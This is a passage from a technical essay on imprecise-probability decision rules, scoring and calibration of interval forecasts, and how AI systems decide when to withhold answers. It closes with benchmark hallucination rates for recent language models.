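*Maximality* discards an option only if some other option has a higher expected score under every distribution in the credal set. *E-admissibility* keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Here both rules keep answering A, which is best if A's probability is above 0.6, and abstaining, which is best if it is below. The system then needs another way to choose between them, such as applying maximin or asking a person.

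*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) shows how the decision rules differ using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Heads pays | Tails pays | Expected value | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
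| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Bet 4 is always worth less than the guaranteed 2.35 of bet 5, so even interval dominance rules it out. Bet 6 is worth less than bet 1 for every chance of heads in the range. Interval dominance does not rule out bet 6, because it compares bet 6's highest value with bet 1's lowest, and these occur at different chances of heads. Bet 5 is never the best bet for any chance of heads in the range, though no other single bet beats it across the whole range.

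In general, every E-admissible option is also maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Interval dominance therefore never rules out more options than the other two rules. Maximin is cautious in a different way, because it usually selects one option, the safest, even in complete ignorance. Here it selects bet 5, although choosing at random between bet 2 (with a 20% chance) and bet 3 (with an 80% chance) has an expected value of 2.40 whatever the chance of heads.

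Interval dominance and maximality can lead a system to offer different answers. Suppose one network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. Both networks give A the highest probability, so maximality returns A alone. Interval dominance returns "A or B", because A's lower probability of 0.40 is below B's upper probability of 0.42. But interval dominance is faster, needing 2,000 worst-case or best-case calculations for a thousand options, while maximality needs 999,000. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter.

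Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply interval dominance to several fine-tuned versions of one language model. If this rules out all answers but one, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it lists the answers that remain. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a single answer 73–91% of the time, depending on the model and the data set, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the share of single answers fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

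They count it as an advantage that the rule has no threshold to set. However, it also means that the rule takes no account of what a mistake costs. If the best of five answers has a probability between 0.30 and 0.32 and none of the others exceeds 0.20, the rule commits to an answer that is probably wrong. (The paper treats a cost-sensitive version separately.)

A builder can also score a list of answers differently from a single answer. Suppose "A or B" earns half a point if it contains the right answer and loses 1.5 points otherwise. C has a probability of at most 0.15, so the pair has an expected score of at least 0.5 × 0.85 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.2. Under maximin, the system now offers the pair instead of abstaining. A precise forecaster with probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 would also offer the pair, because its expected score is 0.3 for the pair and 0.125 for A alone.

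### Getting one number from an interval

Some users need a single probability, so a builder has to choose a point in the interval. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Robust Forecasting*, derive the best choice under two worst-case standards. They study cases where more data of the same kind would not help. In their simulated example, a forecaster has data on an unlimited number of people but only two observations of each. For someone whose last outcome was "no", models that fit the data equally well put the probability that the next is "yes" anywhere from 0.30 to 0.68.

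Take an interval from 0.3 to 0.8, and suppose the user grades forecasts by squared error. If the true probability is p and the system reports d, the expected error is

p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d² = p(1 − 2d) + d².

One standard is to minimise the largest expected error. At d = 0.5, the term with p vanishes, so the expected error is 0.25 whatever the value of p. The expected error could reach 0.2725 for a report of 0.55 (if p is 0.3) and 0.2825 for a report of 0.45 (if p is 0.8). The best report by this standard is therefore 0.50.

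The other standard is to minimise the largest regret, which is the expected error beyond that of a forecaster who knew p. That forecaster would report p and have an expected error of p(1 − p), so the regret from reporting d is (p − d)². This is largest at the end of the interval further from d, so the best report is the midpoint, 0.55.

Worst-case loss and worst-case regret can give very different reports. Under worst-case loss, the report is 0.5 for any interval that contains 0.5. For an interval from 0.49 to 0.99, worst-case loss therefore gives 0.5, while worst-case regret gives 0.74. If the interval is entirely above or below 0.5, worst-case loss gives the end nearer to 0.5, such as 0.6 for an interval from 0.6 to 0.9. A user who wants to know which outcome the evidence favors will usually learn more from the regret forecast.

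Regret also changes the decision in the three-answer example. Answering A could be up to 0.125 points worse than abstaining, but abstaining could be up to 0.375 points worse than answering A. The regret rule therefore favors answering A, as does Chow's rule when applied to the interval's midpoint of 0.65.

Maximin depends on how the builder writes down the payoffs. Suppose the builder records a loss of 1.5 for a wrong answer, 1 for silence when A was right, and 0 for anything else. A forecaster with a precise probability for A still answers only when it is above 0.6. But the worst expected loss is now 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675 for answering A and 0.75 for silence, so maximin switches from silence to A. Christensen and colleagues use losses of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. The regret rule leads to the same decision under both sets of payoffs.

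### A rarely observed hazard

The driving experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* tests what happens when a system has little data about a danger. A simulated car has to reach a goal on a grid. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. A detour takes 26 steps and has no crash risk. The car loses 1 point for each step, gains 40 for reaching the goal, and loses 8 if it crashes, which ends the drive. The direct road has an expected reward of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour.

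The agents do not know the crash probabilities and must plan from a fixed record. It contains 1,000 observations of every ordinary square but only 1 to 50 of each hazard square. Löhr and co-authors compared three agents:

- One took the observed crash frequencies as true and maximised expected reward.
- One also took the frequencies as true, but judged each route by its worst outcomes.
- One judged routes by their worst outcomes too, but replaced each frequency with an interval and assumed the worst within it.

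Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures bad outcomes by averaging over a fixed share of the worst ones, here the worst tenth. More than a tenth of drives on the direct road end in a crash, so the worst tenth are all crashes, each with a negative reward. The worst tenth of drives on the detour earn 14. An agent that knows the crash probabilities and uses CVaR takes the detour, although the detour's expected reward is lower.

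Without enough observations, the measure alone offers no protection. If each hazard square appears once in the record, there is a 73% chance that none of the three on the direct road shows a crash. The observed crash frequency is then zero, so the second agent drives straight through. The interval agent allows for a crash probability of up to 85% after one crash-free observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. It never crashed, however many observations it had, while the agent that maximised expected reward crashed in about 27% of drives.

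The interval and the tail measure serve different purposes. An agent that used only the interval would switch to the direct road once it had enough data to estimate the 10% risk precisely, because that road has the higher expected reward.

The comparison leaves out a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior. With a flat prior, such an agent would estimate the crash probability per square at one third after one crash-free observation and at 10% after eight. It would then put the direct road's total risk at about 70% or 27%, respectively, and would reject that road under the same tail measure. The experiment therefore shows that treating "no crashes so far" as "no risk" is dangerous, but not that avoiding this mistake requires a credal set.

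By taking the safer detour, the interval agent also earned 6.4 fewer points per drive than the expected reward of the direct road. If the penalty for a crash were more than about 32 points instead of 8, the detour would have the higher expected reward as well. A builder who considers crashes unacceptable could therefore start by setting a realistic penalty for them.

Worst-case reasoning can also make the safe route look dangerous. After 1,000 crash-free observations of each ordinary square, the upper limit on the chance of a crash is still about 0.2% per square, which adds up to 4.6% over the detour. With 100 observations per square, the limit for the whole detour would be about 38%.

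The tail measure is also unsuitable for grading honest forecasts. The paper gives an example with a true probability of 0.8, the logarithmic score (which penalises a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened), and a rule that ignores losses below 0.5. The best report is then about 0.61 rather than 0.8. The lower report reduces the loss if the unlikely outcome occurs, and its loss if the likely outcome occurs is still too small to count.

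### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. You know that both are coming, you will learn nothing in between, and you care only about money.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
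- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

If you accept both bets, you gain $5 whatever the weather. An agent who assigns a precise probability p to rain will find bet A favourable if p is below 0.6 and bet B favourable if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so such an agent never has reason to refuse both bets.

Now suppose your probability of rain is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. Under E-admissibility or maximality, you may refuse each bet, and so may end up with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain. Elga considers this plainly irrational and examines several ways to prevent it:

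- You could bet according to the midpoint, 0.45. You would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, Elga asks, how can it support a precise price?
- Refusing bet A could narrow your interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that you accept bet B. But refusing a bet tells you nothing about the weather.
- You could plan to accept B if you refuse A, or treat refusing both as an irrational sequence. You would then have to accept B after refusing A, but could refuse it if nobody had offered you A. Yet the possible gains and losses from B are the same in both cases, and they are all you care about.

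The argument applies directly to systems that can abstain. Dividing the payoffs by 15 turns each bet into an answer that earns 1 point if right and loses two thirds of a point if wrong. The problem can also arise with a higher penalty of 1.5 points. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and each has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The system must decide whether to assert "not A", "not B" and "not C". Each statement has a lower probability of 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so a maximin system that judges them one at a time abstains on all three. It would earn 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points for certain by asserting all three.

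Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that maximin escapes the original argument. He explains that a maximin agent who knows both bets are coming can predict its own later choice. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and gain nothing. If it accepts A, it will then accept B, because doing so turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. It therefore accepts both. This works only if the agent foresees the second bet, and a system that handles each request separately does not. Elga adds that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, the kind of loss that dilation can cause.

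*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) gives another rule that handles the two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for interval agents to escape. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an interval agent can make reasonable sequences of choices. It defends rules that let an agent refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bradley and Steele's point that, if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules would not make intervals a bad description of belief.

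Intervals are also supported by an example with a bag like Halpern's, but holding 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Maximin fits both choices, but no single set of probabilities does, because the first choice requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. However, people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the bag, and a precise forecaster could share that suspicion.

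The practical lesson from Elga is that a worst-case rule that looks prudent for one question can give up a guaranteed gain over several. Builders should therefore apply the rule to the whole batch of decisions where possible.

### Is a calibrated probability enough?

Many engineers would instead put a threshold on a calibrated probability and abstain below it. If the probabilities are right, setting that threshold by Chow's rule gives the highest possible expected score, and users with different penalties can apply their own thresholds to the same probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that rewarding a language model across all thresholds equally amounts to rewarding correct answers and penalising the squared error of its stated confidence, so a system can learn to abstain at any threshold by learning to report one good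 probability.

Language models already use their confidence somewhat like this when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained more often when its calibrated confidence was lower. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. That threshold would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points for a wrong answer, if a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), He, He and colleagues trained a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

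The model responded to the target, but when the target was 90%, its accuracy was only 81%. With the matching penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, that accuracy loses an average of 0.9 points per answer, so the model would have scored better by never answering. As He and colleagues note, Chow's threshold guarantees the target accuracy only if the model's uncertainty matches its real chance of being right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also notes that probabilities are difficult to estimate with deep neural networks.

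A system can be perfectly calibrated and still miss differences between cases, as with the sealed devices. Suppose a system gives every answer a probability of 0.65. It gets 80% right on the half of the questions that are familiar and 50% right on the unfamiliar half. Overall it is right 65% of the time, so it is calibrated. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1.5 and abstaining scores 0, the system averages 0.125 points per question by answering everything. It would average 0.25 if it abstained on the unfamiliar half.

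Intervals that were wide only for the unfamiliar questions would achieve this under maximin. A better precise forecaster that reported 0.8 and 0.5 would also achieve it. The gain comes from knowing which questions are unfamiliar, and an interval is most useful when the system can recognise them but has no record of how often it gets them right. If every interval were 0.2 wide and centred on the precise forecast, maximin would make the same decisions as Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.6, so the intervals would add nothing.

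The effect of caution on the score can also be measured. Suppose a maximin system abstains on 1,000 questions like the original one, where the probability of A is between 0.55 and 0.75. If A turns out to be right 65% of the time, abstaining gives up 125 points that answering A would have earned. If A is right 55% of the time, abstaining saves 125 points. Answering and abstaining score the same at 60%. To find out whether abstaining improves the score, the builder has to record the answers the system would have given and check a sample of them.

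## Scoring and checking interval forecasts

Anyone who pays experts, compares forecasting systems or trains a network has to score forecasts against what happened. People adapt their reports to the scoring rule, and training adapts a network's outputs to it. Some scoring rules for single probabilities give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. No scoring rule does this for intervals, so a user judging a forecast of "between 0.2 and 0.6" has to rely on a weaker standard.

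### Why honesty pays for a single probability

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but may report any number q. The squared-error score, also known as the Brier score, is a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if q = p. With a belief of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. A score is *strictly proper* if, as here, reporting the forecaster's true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. It is merely proper if other reports can tie with the true one.

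Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1. That score encourages forecasters to claim certainty whenever they lean one way.

### Why no score does this for intervals

The obvious way to extend the squared-error score to intervals is to apply it to one end. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider a version that uses whichever end is closer to the outcome. The vacuous forecast, 0 to 1, then never incurs a penalty. Using the further end instead favours false precision, much as a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining favours guessing. For example, the forecast "0.2 to 0.6" loses 0.64 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a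 flat 0.4 loses only 0.36 and 0.16.

No formula can avoid both faults. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call a score for credal sets proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set. The score is strictly proper if the honest report also does better than each alternative under at least one of those distributions. With two outcomes, a few lines of arithmetic show that no score can be strictly proper. Let the report "0 to 1" earn *a* points if it rains and *b* if it stays dry, and let the report "exactly 0.5" earn *c* and *d*.

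1. A forecaster who knows nothing holds every probability from 0 to 1. For this forecaster, "0 to 1" must do at least as well as "exactly 0.5" even if rain is certain, and even if dry weather is certain. So *a* is at least *c*, and *b* is at least *d*.
2. A forecaster whose belief is exactly 0.5 must expect at least as much from saying so as from saying "0 to 1". So *c* + *d* is at least *a* + *b*.
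3. Both conditions hold only if *c* = *a* and *d* = *b*. The two reports earn the same, whatever the weather.
4. The same reasoning works for "0.2 to 0.6" or any other report that leaves both outcomes possible, with suitable weights in step 2.

Singh and colleagues prove the result for general credal sets and conclude that a proper score must be constant across forecasts, except that it can deduct extra points from a forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. A constant score gives forecasters no incentive to lie, to be honest or to be well informed.

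Seidenfeld and colleagues had already shown that no strictly proper score for lower and upper probabilities can be a single real number, and the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield published a related result in 2017. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general theorem to argue against the philosopher James Joyce, who holds both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that sets of probabilities are the best way to represent beliefs.

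Geometry helps explain these results for continuous scores. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, a score gives each interval two penalties, one for rain and one for dry weather. If no interval may be worse than another for both outcomes, the pairs of penalties must lie along a single curve, on which a lower penalty for rain means a higher penalty for dry weather. Intervals vary in both position and width, so a continuous score cannot place them all on one curve without giving some different intervals the same pair of penalties.

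### Drawing the rule at random

Singh and colleagues avoid the theorem's result by including the forecast's user, who needs some rule for reducing the interval to a single probability before acting on it. In their scheme, the user announces a range of possible rules, then draws one at random after seeing the report.

1. The user announces that the rule will be a random point on the interval, with every point equally likely.
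2. The forecaster reports an interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6.
3. The user draws a position, such as a quarter of the way up, and acts on the probability there, which is 0.45.
4. The forecaster receives a share of the user's resulting gain or loss.

Suppose the gain or loss is a squared error. The forecaster values the deal by applying the same random position to its true interval. If the reported lower end is off by e₁ and the upper end by e₂, dishonesty adds an expected penalty of

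(e₁² + e₁e₂ + e₂²)/3,

which is zero only if both ends are honest. The table shows the added penalty for a forecaster whose true interval is 0.4 to 0.6, under the random rule and under two fixed rules that the user could announce instead.

| Report | Always use the midpoint | Always assume the worst case | Random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
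| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |

Under either fixed rule, some false report scores as well as the honest one. Singh and colleagues found the same in a simulation with the same true interval, where only the random rule made the honest report the unique best one. The user's decision also has to be fine-grained, because if the only choice is whether to take an umbrella, many different intervals lead to the same actions and earn the same reward.

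The scheme assumes that the forecaster has more than a set of probabilities to go on. Honesty looks best to the forecaster only if it agrees to evaluate its own prospects by the user's random rule, which real outcomes do not follow. Over many events that happen half the time, a forecaster who always reports 0.5 averages a penalty of 0.25, and one who reports "0.4 to 0.6" averages about 0.253. A network trained on this score would therefore learn to shrink its intervals to single probabilities, although the scheme can still encourage a forecaster to disclose an interval it already holds. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

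### Judging the forecast by the decisions it leads to

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that an interval can be scored only relative to a decision problem and a data model, which is an idealised description of the data source. The data model may be a credal set. For example, the chance of rain might vary from day to day anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, in which case the range describes the weather rather than the forecaster's ignorance. The user takes the maximin action for the forecast, and the forecast's score is the loss from that action. Its overall grade is the highest average loss under any distribution in the data model.

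On this measure, reporting the true set is never worse than reporting anything else, but it may be no better. If the user's loss is squared error, the maximin action for "0.2 to 0.6" is to announce 0.5, so a plain forecast of 0.5 gets the same grade. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that every decision problem has some data model for which a single probability does as well as the full set.

The set of probabilities becomes necessary when several users rely on one forecast. Suppose a traveller can pay $5 for a taxi or risk $10 of damage from rain, and a farmer can pay $6 to water a field or risk losing $10 if it stays dry. If the forecast chance of rain is 0.2 to 0.6, walking could cost the traveller as much as $6 on average, and not watering could cost the farmer as much as $8, so the traveller takes the taxi and the farmer waters the field. Given a single probability, the traveller would take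 the taxi only if it were above 0.5, and the farmer would water only if it were below 0.4, so no single probability protects both. Fröhlich and Williamson show more generally that, for any forecast that differs from the true set, there is some decision problem on which the true set does strictly better.

They also define calibration by analogy with insurance. A forecast implies how much its user should expect to lose, and it is calibrated if an insurer charging that amount as a premium would break even in the long run. Precise forecasts that score well are also well calibrated, but an imprecise forecast can have the best score and still understate the user's losses. A builder who grades only decisions must therefore check the stated risks separately. This approach also works only if users act on the worst case, and it cannot establish whether the forecaster believed the interval.

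### Accepting a weaker requirement

A third response is to drop the requirement that honesty always be best. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, studies a score that mixes the two faulty versions. It weights the penalty at the end closer to the outcome by α and the penalty at the further end by 1 − α. A high α puts more value on avoiding error, and a low α on pinning down the truth. With squared error and α = 0.7, three reports compare as follows.

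| Report | Penalty, whether or not the event happens |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.30 |

The middle report is certain to score better than the other two. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should therefore report "0.3 to 0.7", and so should a cautious forecaster who knows nothing about a device. At α = 0.9, both should report "0.1 to 0.9", and at 0.5 or below, both should give precise forecasts. The interval's width then reflects the weight in the score instead of the evidence, which removes the reason for using an interval.

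Konek accepts that each weight rules out most intervals and thinks this is desirable, because people can reasonably differ over how much error to risk for a more informative answer. Every interval is allowed under some weight, and a user could find the right weight for each forecaster by other means, but that would require knowing a lot about the forecaster before scoring starts. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) offers a more practical defence. If an expert is excessively afraid of being wrong, a score that encourages a narrower interval than the expert believes may extract useful information. Public health officials might want a score that encourages a wider interval from an expert who is too bold.

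Seidenfeld and colleagues keep strict propriety but give up scoring with a single number. They construct a score for forecasters who use maximin that has several parts, where a later part matters only if the earlier ones are tied. Such a score is hard to average or to train on. Konek points out that standard software for training networks needs a single-number loss that changes smoothly.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also show that scoring works better when a forecast is compared only with forecasts at least as precise. Suppose one forecaster gives each of three outcomes a probability of 0.55 to 0.80, and another gives each 0.25 to 0.50. The intervals are equally wide, but the first forecast is impossible because its lower probabilities add up to 1.65. If each interval is scored at the end closer to the outcome, the first forecast receives a total penalty of 0.645 whatever happens, and the second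 receives 0.375.

One widely used interval score rewards honest ranges, but it is not a counterexample to all this, because each range comes from a single probability distribution and describes no ignorance about that distribution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Delphi group, which ran a forecasting hub with US government funding, asked teams for ranges of case numbers, hospital admissions and deaths. The penalty for each range was its width plus a multiple of the distance by which it missed. For a 90% range the multiple is 20, so the penalty for "1,000 to 1,400 admissions" is 400 if the true number is 1,200 and 400 + 20 × 50 = 1,400 if it is 1,450. Raising the upper end by one adds one point for the extra width and removes 20 points if the true number is higher, so it lowers the expected penalty until the chance of a higher number falls to 5%. If someone used the same score for forecasts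 of the probability of rain, the best report would be "0 to 1" for every belief between 5% and 95%.

### Counting events against the bounds

Even without a score that rewards honesty, a user can check a record of interval forecasts against what happened. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines a criterion for this called imprecise calibration. Forecasts are imprecisely calibrated on a set of events if the number of events that happened lies between the sum of their lower probabilities and the sum of their upper probabilities.

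For ten forecasts of "0.2 to 0.6", the lower probabilities add up to 2 and the upper probabilities add up to 6, so the forecasts pass if between two and six of the events happen. The table compares these forecasts with three other ways of forecasting the same ten events.

| Forecast for each event | Width | 2 events happen | 4 events happen | 7 events happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.4 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
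| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.1 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The vacuous forecast allows anything from zero to ten events, so it always passes, as Höltgen notes. A pass therefore means little unless the reader also knows the interval's width. A report on interval forecasts should give both, because a forecaster can claim any precision it likes, and a narrow interval means little if it doesn't pass.

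Narrower intervals that pass the check put tighter limits on total cost. If each of the ten events would cost a company $100, forecasts of "0.2 to 0.6" that pass limit the total cost to between $200 and $600. Vacuous forecasts of "0 to 1" limit it to between $0 and $1,000, which the company already knew. Höltgen proves a general version for events with different stakes, provided the forecasts pass separately on each group of events with equal stakes.

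Ten events are too few to test the forecasts reliably. If the events are independent and each has a true probability of 0.2, which is inside the interval, the forecasts fail about 38% of the time because fewer than two events happen. If the true probability is 0.7, which is outside the interval, the forecasts still pass about 35% of the time. With 1,000 events, the forecasts practically never pass if the true probability is 0.7. But they still fail almost half the time if it is exactly 0.2, because the count is about as likely to fall below 200 as above it. Allowing a margin of 30 events on each side cuts that failure rate to under 1%.

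Pooling can also hide errors. Suppose a system forecasts exactly 0.4 for five events that never happen, and "0 to 1" for five others, of which three happen. The lower bounds sum to 2 and the upper bounds to 7, so the total of three events passes. Checked alone, the five precise forecasts fail, because they sum to 2 and none of the events happened. Errors can also be hidden when every forecast has the same interval. Suppose ten events each have a forecast of "0.2 to 0.6", but five are certain and five are impossible. The count of five passes because it is between 2 and 6, although no event had a probability inside the interval.

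### Training a network to report its own ignorance

A network learns by minimising a loss, so the lack of a suitable score limits what training can achieve. Some networks output a distribution over probabilities instead of an interval. For the chance of rain, such a network might output a wide distribution around 0.5 when it has little relevant data, and a narrow one when it has a lot. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the losses then in use do not encourage a network to report this width faithfully.

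Squared error shows why interval forecasts are hard to score. Averaging the error over every probability in the spread adds the variance of the spread to the loss, so training drives the spread to zero. If engineers score only the average probability, the spread has no effect on the loss and can take any value. They can add a term that favours wide spreads, but the resulting spread then depends on how heavily they weight that term.

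*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, extends the argument from particular losses to loss functions in general. For example, the well-tested coin and the untried device both get a 50% chance on the next trial, so in both cases the expected loss of any report is half its loss for one outcome plus half its loss for the other. The same report is therefore best for both, and no loss computed from a single outcome can make a narrow spread best for the coin and a wide spread best for the device.

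Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues later changed the data instead of the loss. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), they train a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question. Two tosses of the fair coin match half the time. Two presses of the device have a two-thirds chance of matching under an even spread of belief, because the first press is evidence about the second. An ordinary strictly proper score for the pair can therefore distinguish the two states of knowledge. The method needs two answers to the same question, such as two doctors' labels for one scan or two presses of the button, so it does not help with tomorrow's rain, which happens only once.

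The negative results concern training by loss alone, so they do not rule out intervals that come from an explicit prior, a count of similar cases or a list of surviving hypotheses. The widths of those intervals depend on the builder's assumptions, however, and need checking too.

### A checklist for interval forecasts

- Find out what the interval describes. A user can check a range for a quantity, such as hospital admissions, case by case, but a range for a probability only over many cases.
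- Choose the groups and the margin for chance before looking at the outcomes. Useful groups include forecasts with the same stated interval, events with the same stakes, and familiar and unfamiliar cases.
- In each group, compare the number of events with the sums of the lower and upper probabilities, and state how many forecasts the group contains.
- Beside each result, give the average width and the share of forecasts that were vacuous.
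- Build a rival by adding a fixed margin to a calibrated single probability, with the same average width. If the rival passes as often, the changes in width from case to case have not earned their place.
- Ask what sets the width. Change the prior, the cut-off or the training penalty while keeping the data fixed, and see how far the intervals move.
- Test the system on simulated cases with known probabilities, including some unlike its training data. Only there can anyone check directly whether an interval contains the true probability of a single event.
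- Apply the user's own decision rule to the intervals and to the best available single probability, then compare the losses, both overall and in the worst group.
- Count the forecasts that the system withheld and the events whose outcomes nobody recorded, since either can make a poor record look good.

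## How well language models withhold answers now

A language model can decline to answer without using intervals, or its builder can withhold any answer to which the model gives a probability below a cut-off. An imprecise method is worth using only if it beats both of these baselines. On questions of fact, some leading models now decline to answer nearly all the questions they would get wrong, while others still guess more than half the time.

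### Guesses on questions of fact

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. In October 2026 their employer, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools.

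The test's best-known figure is its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The share of the model's answers that are wrong is usually much lower.

In late October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models did worse, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting may matter too, since Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and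 4% at medium effort.

A model can get a low rate by rarely answering, even if it knows little. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current list, at 8%. Readers therefore need to see accuracy alongside the rate. In the table, the shares of wrong and withheld answers follow from the published scores. The last two columns give the points per 100 questions if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 or 9.

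| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Hallucination rate | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | about 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, Fable 5.2 ranks first on the list. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty reaches about 3. With a penalty of 9, which suits a user who wants 90% confidence, Fable 5.2 would score higher if it withheld every answer, and Argon ranks first despite withholding half of its answers.

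The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to a ninth of the questions it now withholds, and made no new mistakes. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% in the company's Intelligence Index and the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination.

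Figures from the two versions of the test can't be compared directly. On the old version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The new version drops public questions and those that had become too easy, adds new ones, and revises ambiguous or faulty ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models' net scores fell by 2 points on average, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46. Argon's accuracy slipped only from 50% to 48%, while its wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%. Better questions might explain part of the drop in wrong answers, although GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. The rates for GPT-6 Astra (50%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) are more comparable, because both come from version 1.1 at maximum effort.

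### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

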